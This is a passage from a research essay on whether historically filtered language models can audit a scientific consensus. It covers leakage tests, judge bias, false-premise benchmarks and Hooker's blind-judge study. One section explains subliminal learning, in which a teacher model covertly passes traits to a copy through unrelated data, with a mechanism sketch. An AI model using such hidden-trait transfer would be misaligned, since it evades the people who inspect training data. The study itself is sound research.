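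Luo and colleagues still used modern models in the rest of the process. A judge model ranked the candidates by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and the best were kept. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each answer, and people checked the questions for anachronisms. Luo and colleagues trained a copy of their own pretrained model on the resulting 1,000 examples to write questions for many more answers. A judge model filtered the results, leaving 287,860 question-answer pairs.

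The answers were therefore in old words, but modern models influenced which passages counted as answers and what a person might ask about them. Both choices are part of how an auditor frames a subject. A passage on treating ulcers could answer "How do physicians relieve the pain?" or "How do physicians correct the cause?", and an auditor trained on the second question learns that the treatment acts on the cause.

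The rule about words also protects less against a consensus than against anachronism, because most consensuses are expressed in common words arranged in a particular way. The rule would catch "television" in an answer based on a book from 1850. But "Many physicians doubt that acid causes ulcers" contains every word of "Acid causes ulcers", so a program that only compares words would accept the second sentence as an answer drawn from the first.

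Even the way text is divided into tokens can reflect modern writing. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, a personal project page, describes a small model trained on text up to 1543 but using GPT-2's token vocabulary, which suits modern web text. That vocabulary averages 3.88 tokens per word of Old English but only 1.37 per word of modernised prose. Luo and colleagues built a new vocabulary from their own historical text. An audit team could do the same, though having "antacid" as a single token reveals very little compared with a paragraph about antacids.

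The restriction on words doesn't seem to have ruined the model. On 376 prompts that a historical model could reasonably answer, GPT-4o-mini preferred TypewriterLM's answers to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time, even though GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models wrote without the restriction. However, TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, which may have hidden some of the damage.

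### What a leakage test can find

To check whether later knowledge had leaked into the models, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, and kept the 1,744 others that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, could date and explain. They then asked the historical models what each event was and when it happened.

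Gemini also graded the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information. If an answer about an event after the model's cutoff passed, it counted as a leak.

The leakiest version of TypewriterLM met the strict standard on 0.1% of later events and the relaxed standard on 0.6%, or about seven of 1,168. The highest rate for any model under the relaxed standard was 0.9%, for talkie.

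These rates are low partly because the models learn little of what is in their training data. The same version of TypewriterLM met the relaxed standard for only 20.3% of events before 1913, although its training data must have covered most of them. If it meets the standard for about a fifth of the events in its training data, a leak rate of 0.6% suggests that the data covered about 3% of the later events. The true share may be higher, because a model is less likely to learn about an event from one stray document than from hundreds of books.

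Some of the leaks came from simple dating errors. The filter used one date for each source, which for a periodical could be the year the series began. TypewriterLM could therefore learn about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Talkie had similar leaks about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

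Luo and colleagues also ran a test that needs no grader, measuring how well each model predicts the wording of an event's description. The historical models did worse on events after their cutoffs, as they should if the events were new to them. A modern model did about equally well across the centuries.

Both tests depend on the same list of events. Luo and colleagues point out that the model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which neither test would detect. To find those values, someone would have to think of questions that bring them out and then judge the answers.

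A leakage test can find only the kinds of knowledge its designer thought to test for. The gastroenterologists could write one for the acid theory by asking the auditor to complete Schwarz's slogan or explain what vagotomy is for. They would not include a question about the sterile stomach, because they don't think of it as part of the theory.

Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters from a team in Zurich. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that they use only text from before the cutoff in both pretraining and fine-tuning. SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a third-party summary of the project, gives the aim as "uncontaminated bootstrapping", which means turning the model into a chatbot while interfering as little as possible with the value judgements it acquired in pretraining. A model that met this aim would be closer to what an auditor needs than one that merely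 doesn't know about later events.

Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the beliefs and value judgements of their period more reliably, but they don't explain in their essay how they taught the models to converse, or give figures comparing judgements before and after. In an online discussion, iamwil's *History LLMs* (2025), Göttlich said that to prevent leaks, the team drops documents if it doubts the source's dates, assumes the latest date when several are possible, and checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it. These are sensible checks on facts, but they would not show whether learning to chat had changed the model's judgements.

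### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning shows that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. A team could therefore read all its tuning data, find nothing about acid, and still miss an assumption the teacher had passed on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number in the expected format, then trained another copy of the same model on the sequences. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

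The number sequences can carry the preference because the two models started with the same parameters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that made the teacher love owls, and let J describe how the model's output on the number prompts changes when its parameters change. The teacher's numbers then differ from the copy's by about JΔ. If we measure the mismatch by its squared size, one step of training to reduce it moves the copy's parameters by a positive multiple of

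JᵀJΔ

How far this step goes in the direction of Δ depends on ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The copy therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even though the training data has nothing to do with owls. If the copy had started with different parameters, its J would be different and the argument would fail.

The experiments fitted this explanation. Traits passed between copies of one model but generally not between models with different starting points. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, apparently because they share a starting point.

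In later work, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and found that rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Andrew Draganov and colleagues, however, used ordinary text instead of numbers and passed on attitudes, such as fondness for the United Kingdom, to models from other families, even after removing explicit mentions. So a shared starting point seems to matter for number sequences, but prose can carry an attitude without one, perhaps through small choices of wording and emphasis that any model could learn from.

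An auditor trained from scratch doesn't share its initial random parameters with Claude or GPT, so a modern teacher model should be unable to pass on a view of ulcers through numbers or other data unrelated to ulcers. The teacher might still pass on that view through the prose of its example answers.

The original effect could return if the team used copies of its own model. For instance, the team might train one copy of the auditor on the acid theory to make a knowledgeable assistant, have it write harmless practice answers about cooking, and train a clean copy on those answers. The two copies would meet the condition exactly. The same would be true if, to save money, the team started from a released model and took its examples from another version of that model.

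TypewriterLM's question writer is a milder case, because it is a copy of the model that its questions helped to train. It could in principle have passed on something it picked up from Claude's 1,000 questions, but tuning often trains a model to predict only the answers, and here the answers came from old books. The argument about Δ doesn't directly apply to a judge that only chooses between the auditor's own answers, because the auditor isn't imitating the judge's text as it would a teacher's.

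The traits in these experiments were mostly simple, such as liking an animal. Nobody appears to have used unrelated data to pass on a scientific assumption, such as the belief that the stomach is sterile. For an auditor trained from scratch, this route is less worrying than a judge that openly rewards familiar answers.

### When the consensus is the answer key

In the leakage test, Gemini compared each answer with the date on Wikipedia and a reference answer that Gemini had written earlier. It gave credit only for information consistent with the reference. This is reasonable for a question about the date of a treaty, because the reference is very likely right. In an audit, the reference would be the conclusion under test, so the same rule would count a correct disagreement as a mistake.

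A rubric that leaves out the accepted answer can still favor it by rewarding answers that resemble it. A grader in 1980 might give points for naming a mechanism that the literature supports and for being consistent with normal anatomy. An auditor that suggested a bacterial infection would lose points on both standards, even though they sound neutral.

The damage depends on what the team does with the score. Readers can disagree with the grade if the team publishes the auditor's full answer, but if it uses the score to choose which auditor to keep, they may never see what there was to disagree with. Hla chose a version of GPT-1900 in a similar way, keeping the one from the point in training where its physics score peaked.

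Take the invented auditor from earlier with λ = 0, which endorses a false consensus 10% of the time. Now suppose the team treats disagreement as a sign of faulty training and tries again, up to ten times, until an auditor agrees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one auditor endorses a false consensus is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If the consensus is true, agreement within ten attempts is practically certain, so the likelihood ratio of agreement falls from 9 to about 1.5. A limit of three attempts still lowers it to 3.7. Ten independent disagreements would be overwhelming evidence against the consensus, but this team would record them as ten failed models. In practice, attempts with the same data would tend to repeat the same answer, so retraining would produce fewer false endorsements than the formula implies.

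A judge model can also reward the wrong property. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model could pass for a writer of 1905–1914. Their judge was a small model trained to estimate when a text was written. When they gave GPT-4o period passages to continue, the judge mostly placed its continuations in the twenty-first century. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period examples, the judge's estimates for its output were almost identical to those for real period prose.

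Human experts were harder to fool. Asked to pick the real answer to a question from four, one from a period book and three from modern models, they chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Guessing would give 25% for each.

The experts and the automated judge assessed different texts. For the experts, Underwood and colleagues tuned new versions on roughly 200 passages about subjects that people understand differently today, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. The automated judge had learned only to estimate dates, probably from broad features of style, so there was no reason to expect it to detect an idea from the wrong period. Similarly, a judge model trained to recognise good medical writing could give high marks to a conventional explanation of ulcers without assessing whether it is true.

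The experts were not a perfect standard either. In an earlier trial, they judged answers one at a time on whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced them. They agreed 79.4% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All of them found the task difficult, and they often had to do research before deciding.

The style of a test's questions can also change a model's score, even when its knowledge stays the same. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some questions from a common-sense test in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewriting may also have changed the questions' difficulty, but the scores moved in opposite directions, which suggests that each model did better in the kind of English it had learned. An auditor with an unfamiliar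 vocabulary could therefore look less competent than it is.

Having people check the answers more carefully may not be enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

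GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on about 73%, so on average checking the model's answers was no better than trusting them. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Half of them received research suggestions written by GPT-4, which did not help. Many participants explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer.

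Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. No participants did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so some of the added confidence may have come from sources that would have misled anyone. Most participants were also not experts in these subjects, and they got their initial belief from the AI. A gastroenterologist grading an auditor would instead start from a belief shared with colleagues and might well distrust the AI.

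Still, such a grader would naturally reason as the participants described. If the auditor suggested looking for bacteria, a conscientious specialist in 1980 would check the literature. He would find Palmer's study, a few reports that contradicted it, and hundreds of papers about acid, and would probably end up more certain that the auditor was wrong.

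## Whether a capable auditor can reject the frame it was given

A capable auditor might point out what is wrong with a bad frame, as a good student can with a bad exam question. If it usually did, the designer's choices would not push the verdict towards the consensus's errors, and premise (4) of the argument against the designer would fail.

Let r be the chance that an auditor whose frame leaves out the true answer notices the problem and then reasons as well as it would have in a good frame. The invented auditor from earlier would then agree with a false consensus with probability

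0.1 + 0.8λ(1 − r)

With λ = 0.5, the likelihood ratio of agreement is 1.8 if r = 0, 3 if r = 0.5 and 9 if r = 1. The evidence best fits the view that the frame biases the verdict by an amount that varies from one consensus to another. This lies between the pessimistic view that the frame settles the verdict (r close to 0) and the optimistic view that frames are harmless to a strong reasoner (r close to 1). The middle view is inconvenient for an audit team, which would have to estimate r for a consensus whose errors it doesn't know.

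### The best of a bad lot

Doctors making a diagnosis usually list the possible explanations, pick the one that best fits the symptoms and treat it as true. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that this method is reliable only if people have usually thought of the best possible explanation. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that we have no reason to assume they have, and that we may be choosing "the best of a bad lot".

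The pessimist's best argument is that being good at ranking explanations doesn't add any to the list. If a designer asks whether strong acid or a weak stomach lining causes ulcers, a more capable auditor will compare the two more accurately, but its answer will still be one of them.

Adding "none of these" to the list of explanations, roughly as the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed, makes the list complete, but this option predicts nothing, so an auditor looking for the best explanation would hardly ever choose it. Lipton and Alan Musgrave both made a more promising proposal, which is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough. An auditor following this rule might notice that neither acid nor a weak lining explains why ulcers come back after treatment, and refuse to choose. However, philosophers have not agreed on what counts as good enough, and the specialists of 1980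 presumably thought the acid theory qualified.

Davey (2024) defends a stricter rule in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*. We may infer the best explanation only when we have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. This happens relatively late in an inquiry. The gastroenterologists would have said they reached that stage long ago, since Palmer had looked for bacteria and found none. An auditor following Davey's rule would have to judge whether Palmer's result was good enough to rule out infection. It could judge this if the remaining text included Freedberg and Barron's warning about Palmer's stain.

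Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls such replies revisionary because they accept that the rule needs changing. Reactionary replies reject van Fraassen's objection as misguided. Some philosophers argue, for example, that a bad set of options would spoil any form of inference, so the problem isn't specific to this one. Even if they are right, this would be little help to an audit team, because the team wants to know whether the answer is true, and an inference that is no worse than any other can still reach a false answer.

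### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that bad lots are normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he claims that scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and that later research turned up radically different theories that the old evidence had supported just as well. He concludes that today's best theories probably have such rivals too, and calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

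Many of his examples come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin, for instance, thought that parents' features directly caused similar features in their children. He did not consider that both might come from a common cause, the genetic material.

If Stanford is right, a designer can't fix the frame by offering more answers, because she would have to think of the missing theory herself. Philip Kitcher replies that we should keep our confidence in a theory until somebody produces a rival. That is sensible advice for a scientist deciding what to believe, but it is less useful to an audit team, because one reason to run an audit is to find out whether a rival exists.

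The main reply to Stanford is that he draws a conclusion about science from the failures of individual scientists. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, develops this objection, which Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith made earlier. Darwin missed the alternative, but other scientists found it fairly soon by historical standards. There are now many more scientists, and they have had longer to look. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is skewed because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. We would expect the replacements to be theories nobody had thought of at the time, which tells us little about theories that have survived.

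The reply is a better defense of science than of an auditor. Ruhmkorff grants, for the sake of argument, that an individual scientist is unlikely to think of the missing theory, and a single auditor is more like an individual scientist than a scientific community. Many auditors trained on the same filtered text would not form such a community either if they all made the same mistakes.

However, consensuses often go wrong even when someone has already thought of the better theory. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* points out that many discarded theories had known rivals. For example, the idea that bacteria cause ulcers was old, but specialists had dismissed it. In such cases, an auditor would only have to take a neglected report seriously, which is presumably easier than inventing a theory. So r should be higher when the true answer is in the remaining text,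 though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Why no question is free of assumptions

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that every question presupposes something. On his view, a designer cannot avoid the problem by finding a neutral wording, because none exists.

Collingwood's example, in a summary by the research publisher EBSCO, is a cord he saw stretched above the deck of a freighter. He recognised it as a clothesline, which he could not have done without first assuming that somebody had put it there on purpose. That assumption answers an earlier question, whether the cord was there on purpose or by accident, and that question has its own presuppositions. Collingwood thought the chain ends in an absolute presupposition, which does not answer any question. *Collingwood and Logical Positivism* explains that he believed every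 science has a foundation. He also thought nobody can prove an absolute presupposition, because proof already depends on it.

If Collingwood is right, the designer can't avoid making assumptions and can only choose which ones to make. That doesn't mean her assumptions are false or favour the consensus. For example, the question "What causes ulcers?" correctly assumes that ulcers have a cause.

The assumption that misled the gastroenterologists, that bacteria cannot live in the stomach, was not absolute either. It answers an ordinary question, which Warren settled with a microscope and a silver stain. An auditor that thought to ask that question could therefore doubt the assumption without rejecting the rest of medicine.

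A true absolute presupposition would be harder to escape. Medical writers in 1980 assumed that diseases have natural causes, whatever they thought about acid. No filter would remove this assumption, and an auditor without it would have trouble explaining any disease.

### Evelyn Hooker's blind judges

The optimist can cite a case in which experts used their field's own methods and found evidence against its consensus. In the 1950s, American psychiatrists generally regarded homosexuality as an illness. A 1955 report by the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry called persistent homosexual behaviour in adults a symptom of severe emotional disorder. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker tested this view at the University of California, Los Angeles.

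Hooker (1957), in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, gives two reasons to doubt the earlier evidence. Clinicians who knew that a man was homosexual would find it hard to set their theories aside, and few clinicians had examined homosexual men who were not patients, prisoners or soldiers in disciplinary barracks. She therefore changed how she had the men judged and which men she studied. In *Reflections of a 40-Year Exploration*, Hooker (1992) recalls applying in 1953 for a grant to study men who were neither patients nor prisoners.

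She found 30 homosexual men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation whose members took part and recruited their friends, and 30 heterosexual men through community organisations. She paired each homosexual man with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education. The average IQ was 115.4 in the homosexual group and 116.2 in the heterosexual group. She excluded anyone who was in therapy, along with five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed at the first screening.

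All 60 men took the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Many clinicians considered it the best way to assess a whole personality, and some used it to diagnose homosexuality. The men also made up stories about pictures in two other tests, the TAT and the MAPS. Hooker put the Rorschach records in random order and removed all identifying details except age. Two Rorschach experts, Bruno Klopfer and Mortimer Meyer, then rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as the average for the whole population. Edwin Shneidman did the same with the stories.

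| Judge | Homosexual men rated average or better | Heterosexual men rated average or better |
|---|---|---|
| First Rorschach judge | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Second Rorschach judge | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Judge of the stories | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

None of the three judges rated the groups significantly differently. Hooker then gave the Rorschach judges the matched pairs and asked them to pick out the homosexual man in each. One was right on 17 pairs and the other on 18, while guessing would get 15 right on average. They complained that many pairs offered no clues. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Hooker found a few significant differences when she scored the tests herself, but not enough to tell the groups apart reliably.

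The study counts against the strong pessimist. The judges used the field's tests and their own idea of normal adjustment, and their ratings still contradicted the consensus. But the study doesn't show that blinding the judges made this possible, because Hooker had also changed whom they were judging.

The stories help to separate the effects of the two changes. Nearly all the homosexual men told an openly homosexual story about at least one picture, so Shneidman usually found out which group a man belonged to. He still rated the two groups about equally. The Rorschach judges remarked that the records they took to be from homosexual men were unlike the disturbed ones they knew from the clinic. This suggests that the new sample explains most of the result. If Hooker had given the judges records from homosexual patients and healthy heterosexual men, they would probably have rated the patients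 worse, even without knowing who was who, and the study would have seemed to confirm the consensus.

Blinding may have mattered a little. For half the men, Shneidman judged the two sets of stories separately, without knowing which sets came from the same person. One man revealed his homosexuality in one set but not in the other. Shneidman described him as somewhat schizoid and gave him a 3 on the first, but took him for a heterosexual and gave him a 2 on the second. This is only one case, though, and the two sets came from different tests. Shneidman may also have been unusually open-minded, since Hooker's judges took part largely because they thought the project was important.

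Hooker also narrowed the question to whether homosexuality is "necessarily a symptom of pathology". One well-adjusted homosexual man is enough to show that it is not. She could not say how well adjusted homosexual men were on average, because her groups were not random samples and she had screened both for obvious disturbance. That would have required a representative sample, which she thought would be extremely difficult to get.

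Hooker herself listed several ways defenders of the consensus could still explain her findings. The tests might miss the defect, for example, or it might appear only in erotic situations. The American Psychiatric Association did not remove homosexuality from its list of disorders until 1973.

A filter hides the accepted conclusion from an auditor, roughly as blinding did for Hooker's judges, but it doesn't change the sample. If a team removed every statement that homosexuality is an illness from the psychiatric literature of 1950, the remaining case reports would still describe patients and prisoners, many of them in distress. An auditor that took the reports at face value would reach the consensus again. A better auditor might see from the reports where the men came from and object that nobody had studied men outside clinics and prisons. It could rightly refuse to endorse the consensus,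 but it would have no evidence about the men Hooker went out to find.

### How often language models reject a false premise

Researchers have tested whether language models notice when a question assumes something false. How often the models notice ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and the wording.

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that a GPT model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. The rates also varied with the kind of phrase that carried the presupposition. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the effect of wording alone, taking 25 facts and putting the matching falsehoods to a small model, Minerva-7B, in five different ways. The model got 18 of the 25 wrong when the question simply presupposed the falsehood, but only 3 wrong under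 a framing the researchers label "false premise".

A larger comparison from 2026, BullshitBench v2, uses 100 nonsensical questions that sound legitimate because they contain real technical terms. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports results for 88 model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. Three models graded the answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which therefore helped grade its own. The judges agreed about 80% of the time. Models released since then may do better.

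Larger models tended to be better at rejecting bad questions. But letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help, and in several model families it made things worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so they use extra reasoning to build an answer instead of checking the question. If so, a model could become much better at medicine without becoming much better at rejecting a bad medical question.

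If an auditor rejected bad frames as often as these models rejected nonsense, then with λ = 0.5 its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate and 2.9 at GPT-5.4's. An audit team shouldn't use these figures, because a bad frame in a real audit would be much harder to spot. Anyone who understands the terms can recognize a nonsensical question, but asking whether ulcers come from strong acid or a weak lining makes sense, even though neither option is the answer.

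Models do worse on false premises that people hold sincerely. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false premise. It tested whether five models' confidence in their answers could distinguish 500 sound questions from 500 with a false premise. Confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Asking the models directly whether the questions were sound didn't help much. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the false-premise questions 0.84. That model is small and fairly old, but its mistake is relevant to an audit because a team that shares the consensus will also ask its question sincerely.

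An auditor can also reject too many premises. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that most tests contain far more false-premise questions than people ask, and often don't measure how models handle normal questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one audit question in twenty has a false premise. An auditor that rejects 90% of the false premises and 10% of the true ones would be right in only about a third of its rejections, and the team would soon learn to ignore them.

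Models can be bad at rejecting false premises without being too cautious in general. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model. The model invented an answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Comparable small models did much better on the false-premise questions.

Even when a model objects, readers may miss the objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes language models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective. If an auditor's doubt that the stomach is sterile appeared in the eighth paragraph of a reply about acid, a grader might overlook it, and it would then not affect the verdict.

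In all these tests, the people who wrote or labelled the questions already knew which premises were false. This limitation matters more for auditing than for ordinary use. The models often contained the correct information too. In 25 of Minerva-7B's 29 errors across all five wordings, the researchers could find the true answer in the model's internal activity while it stated the false one, so the model needed only to use information it already had.

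An auditor of the acid theory would be in a different position, because its training text would have taught it that the stomach is sterile. It could reject that premise only by weighing the supporting evidence and finding it weak. Nobody can write a test from a consensus's current blind spots, because writing the questions would require knowing them. A low score on the existing tests is a good reason to distrust an auditor, but a high score is little evidence of how it would handle an assumption that its designers and textbooks all share.

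### People inherit frames too

One could object that this argument would apply equally to human scientists, who also learn their subject from people who hold the consensus and ask questions in its terms. Yet Warren found his bacteria and psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness, so learning a subject this way isn't enough to trap them.

The objection counts against the claim that r is always 0, but not against the weaker claim that agreement within a shared frame is poor evidence. Gastroenterologists agreed for decades that acid caused ulcers, and their agreement turned out to be much weaker evidence than it seemed. This case suggests that the weaker claim applies to human experts as well as to an auditor.

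How people escaped still matters, because an auditor may not have the same means. New instruments and methods, such as the flexible endoscope and the silver stain, helped Warren a great deal. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin similarly argued that new instruments change what scientists can observe, so later evidence may separate rival theories that fit all of today's observations. An auditor confined to filtered text has no instruments. It can recommend an observation, but until someone else makes it, the auditor has only the results that people have already recorded.

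The auditor can more easily find anomalies, which are observations that the accepted theory explains badly. Relapsing ulcers were in the literature, and a model can read far more of it than any specialist can. It might also connect reports from fields whose members never read each other's journals. But the filter may have removed many of the anomalies along with the work of the critics who collected them. Anomalies also rarely overturn a theory by themselves, because people can usually explain them away, and sometimes they are right to do so. An auditor that treated every anomaly as a refutation would have rejected Newton's theory because of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which were caused by Neptune's gravity.

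Outsiders also helped. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that science is more objective when it includes people with different values and assumptions, because evidence alone doesn't settle which theory to accept. Hooker was a psychologist testing a psychiatric doctrine, and she depended on gay men who had their own reasons to doubt it. Like Warren and Marshall, she had not built a career on the view she helped overturn.

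An auditor has no career to protect either, so it may be more willing to say something unwelcome, unless its training has rewarded agreement. But these outsiders also had knowledge that the specialists lacked. Hooker could reach men whom psychiatrists seldom saw, and Warren had seen the bacteria under his microscope. A model trained on the specialists' own literature would lack such knowledge. It might gain some from other fields, such as bacteriology in the ulcer case, if the designer kept texts from those fields in the library and those texts recorded what the specialists were missing.

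## Ways to measure and reduce the designer's influence

If a team can't count on its auditor to reject a bad frame, it can try to measure how much its own choices affect the verdict, or it can let other people make some of those choices. Nearly all the methods are untested on audits, but several have been used in forensic science, physics or social science, which gives some idea of what they can achieve.

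### Several designers, one library

The simplest way to measure the designer's influence is to have several designers work separately from the same library and instruction, then train an auditor on what each one produces. This covers every route of influence at once, because each designer writes the filter, the question, the example answers and the grading standard. If verdicts differ more between designers than between repeated runs under one designer, the designers are influencing the result.

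For this purpose, adding designers is far more useful than adding runs. Suppose k designers each produce m verdicts, and the errors of any two verdicts from the same designer correlate at ρ. The effective number of verdicts, meaning the number of independent verdicts whose average would be equally precise, is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that verdicts from runs under the same designer have a correlation ρ of 0.6. Thirty runs under one designer then count as about 1.6 independent verdicts, while thirty runs split evenly among six designers count as about 8.8.

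That calculation treats different designers' errors as unrelated, which is unlikely if they all learned gastroenterology from the same textbooks. Let τ be the correlation between verdicts from different designers. Each verdict now also shares errors with the (k − 1)m verdicts from the other designers, and the effective number becomes

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)mτ)

If ρ is at least as large as τ, this cannot exceed 1/τ, however many designers the team hires. With τ = 0.2, also an invented value, the limit is 5.

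| Designers | Runs each | Effective verdicts, τ = 0 | Effective verdicts, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 4.4 |

The team can't measure τ by comparing its designers. An error that everyone shares moves all the verdicts together, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them. In the example with six designers, the team would estimate the correlation within a designer as (ρ − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0.5, and conclude that it had 10 effective verdicts when it had 3.6.

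Real correlations can be larger than these. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Hossain and colleagues found that ten freely downloadable models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that choosing different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. A team that uses six language models as designers therefore can't assume that they are equivalent to six independent designers.

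Many-analyst studies, in which separate teams analyse the same dataset, are the nearest human equivalent. *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) describes asking 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card. But Silberzahn and Uhlmann warn that somebody still has to choose the hypothesis, the data and the variables for everyone. The project did not consider whether a player was darker or lighter than most of his teammates, so having 29 teams did not help to show whether that mattered. Similarly, six designers with the same ulcer library would all lack the biopsies that nobody had taken.

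The main cost is training. The consciousness planners expect to spend $3 million to $30 million on computing for one large model, so six models would cost $18 million to $180 million. Smaller models would be much cheaper but might not be able to weigh a medical theory. The team can learn more from each model by combining the designers' choices. If it puts all six designers' questions to all six models, and all six designers grade every answer, it has 216 graded verdicts from six filtered libraries. It can then see whether the verdict depends more on who wrote the filter, who wrote the question or who graded the answer.

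### Control filters and reworded questions

A filtered auditor may give a strange answer because it has lost a lot of text. To check for this, a team can use a control filter, which applies the same removal method to an unrelated topic. The gastroenterologists could remove the accepted explanation of scurvy, a lack of vitamin C, and ask the resulting model what causes the disease. If it can't recover the correct explanation from the case reports that remain, its failure to reach the acid theory in the real audit would be little evidence against that theory.

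The consciousness planners have considered a control of this kind, and running it first might be sensible because it would show how easily a model rebuilds any concept after filtering. Levine and colleagues instead compared talkie with a "modern twin", which had the same design and the same amount of computing but was trained on current web text. Talkie did worse on knowledge tests, but about half the gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Without the twin, they could not have told how much of talkie's weakness came from the tests.

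Each control requires another training run. It also tests the filtering method more than the designer's influence, because the same people write both filters. Gastroenterologists have no special blind spot about scurvy, so their scurvy filter could work perfectly while their ulcer filter left in the assumption that the stomach is sterile. The topics may also differ in how hard they are to filter. A theory that runs through every textbook is harder to remove cleanly than one confined to a few chapters, so a fair control topic would have to be about as widespread as the real one.

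Rewording the question takes very little work, since the team can put a hundred versions to a model it has already trained. This addresses only the wording, but it quickly exposes a verdict that depends on one phrase. The versions should come from people in different fields, because a hundred paraphrases by one gastroenterologist will probably share the same presuppositions. A stable answer is only mildly reassuring, because if the texts in an auditor's library describe the stomach as sterile wherever they mention it, the auditor could reject infection under every wording.

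### Planting an error

Comparing designers, filters or wordings shows how much the verdict varies, but the team still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. In a planted-error test, it does, because the researchers choose a consensus they know to be false. The test could run as follows:

1. Researchers invent a disease with a known cause and write a library about it, in which most of the authors accept a false theory.
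2. They randomly divide the designers into two groups. One group learns the subject from textbooks that teach the false theory, and the other learns the same facts without it. The researchers check that the first group believes the theory.
3. Both groups get the same library and the same instruction to withhold the accepted theory. Each designer then writes a filter, a question and a grading standard.
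4. The researchers train the same kind of model for every designer and count how many auditors endorse the false theory.
5. They repeat all this with a library whose accepted theory is true.

This is the most direct test of the claim that designers pass on the consensus's errors. Random assignment makes the designers' beliefs the only systematic difference between the groups. The known answer shows whether the believers' auditors err towards the false theory or just err more. The last step is necessary because auditors that endorse every theory would also endorse the false one. Comparing the two libraries gives the likelihood ratio of agreement without having to guess λ.

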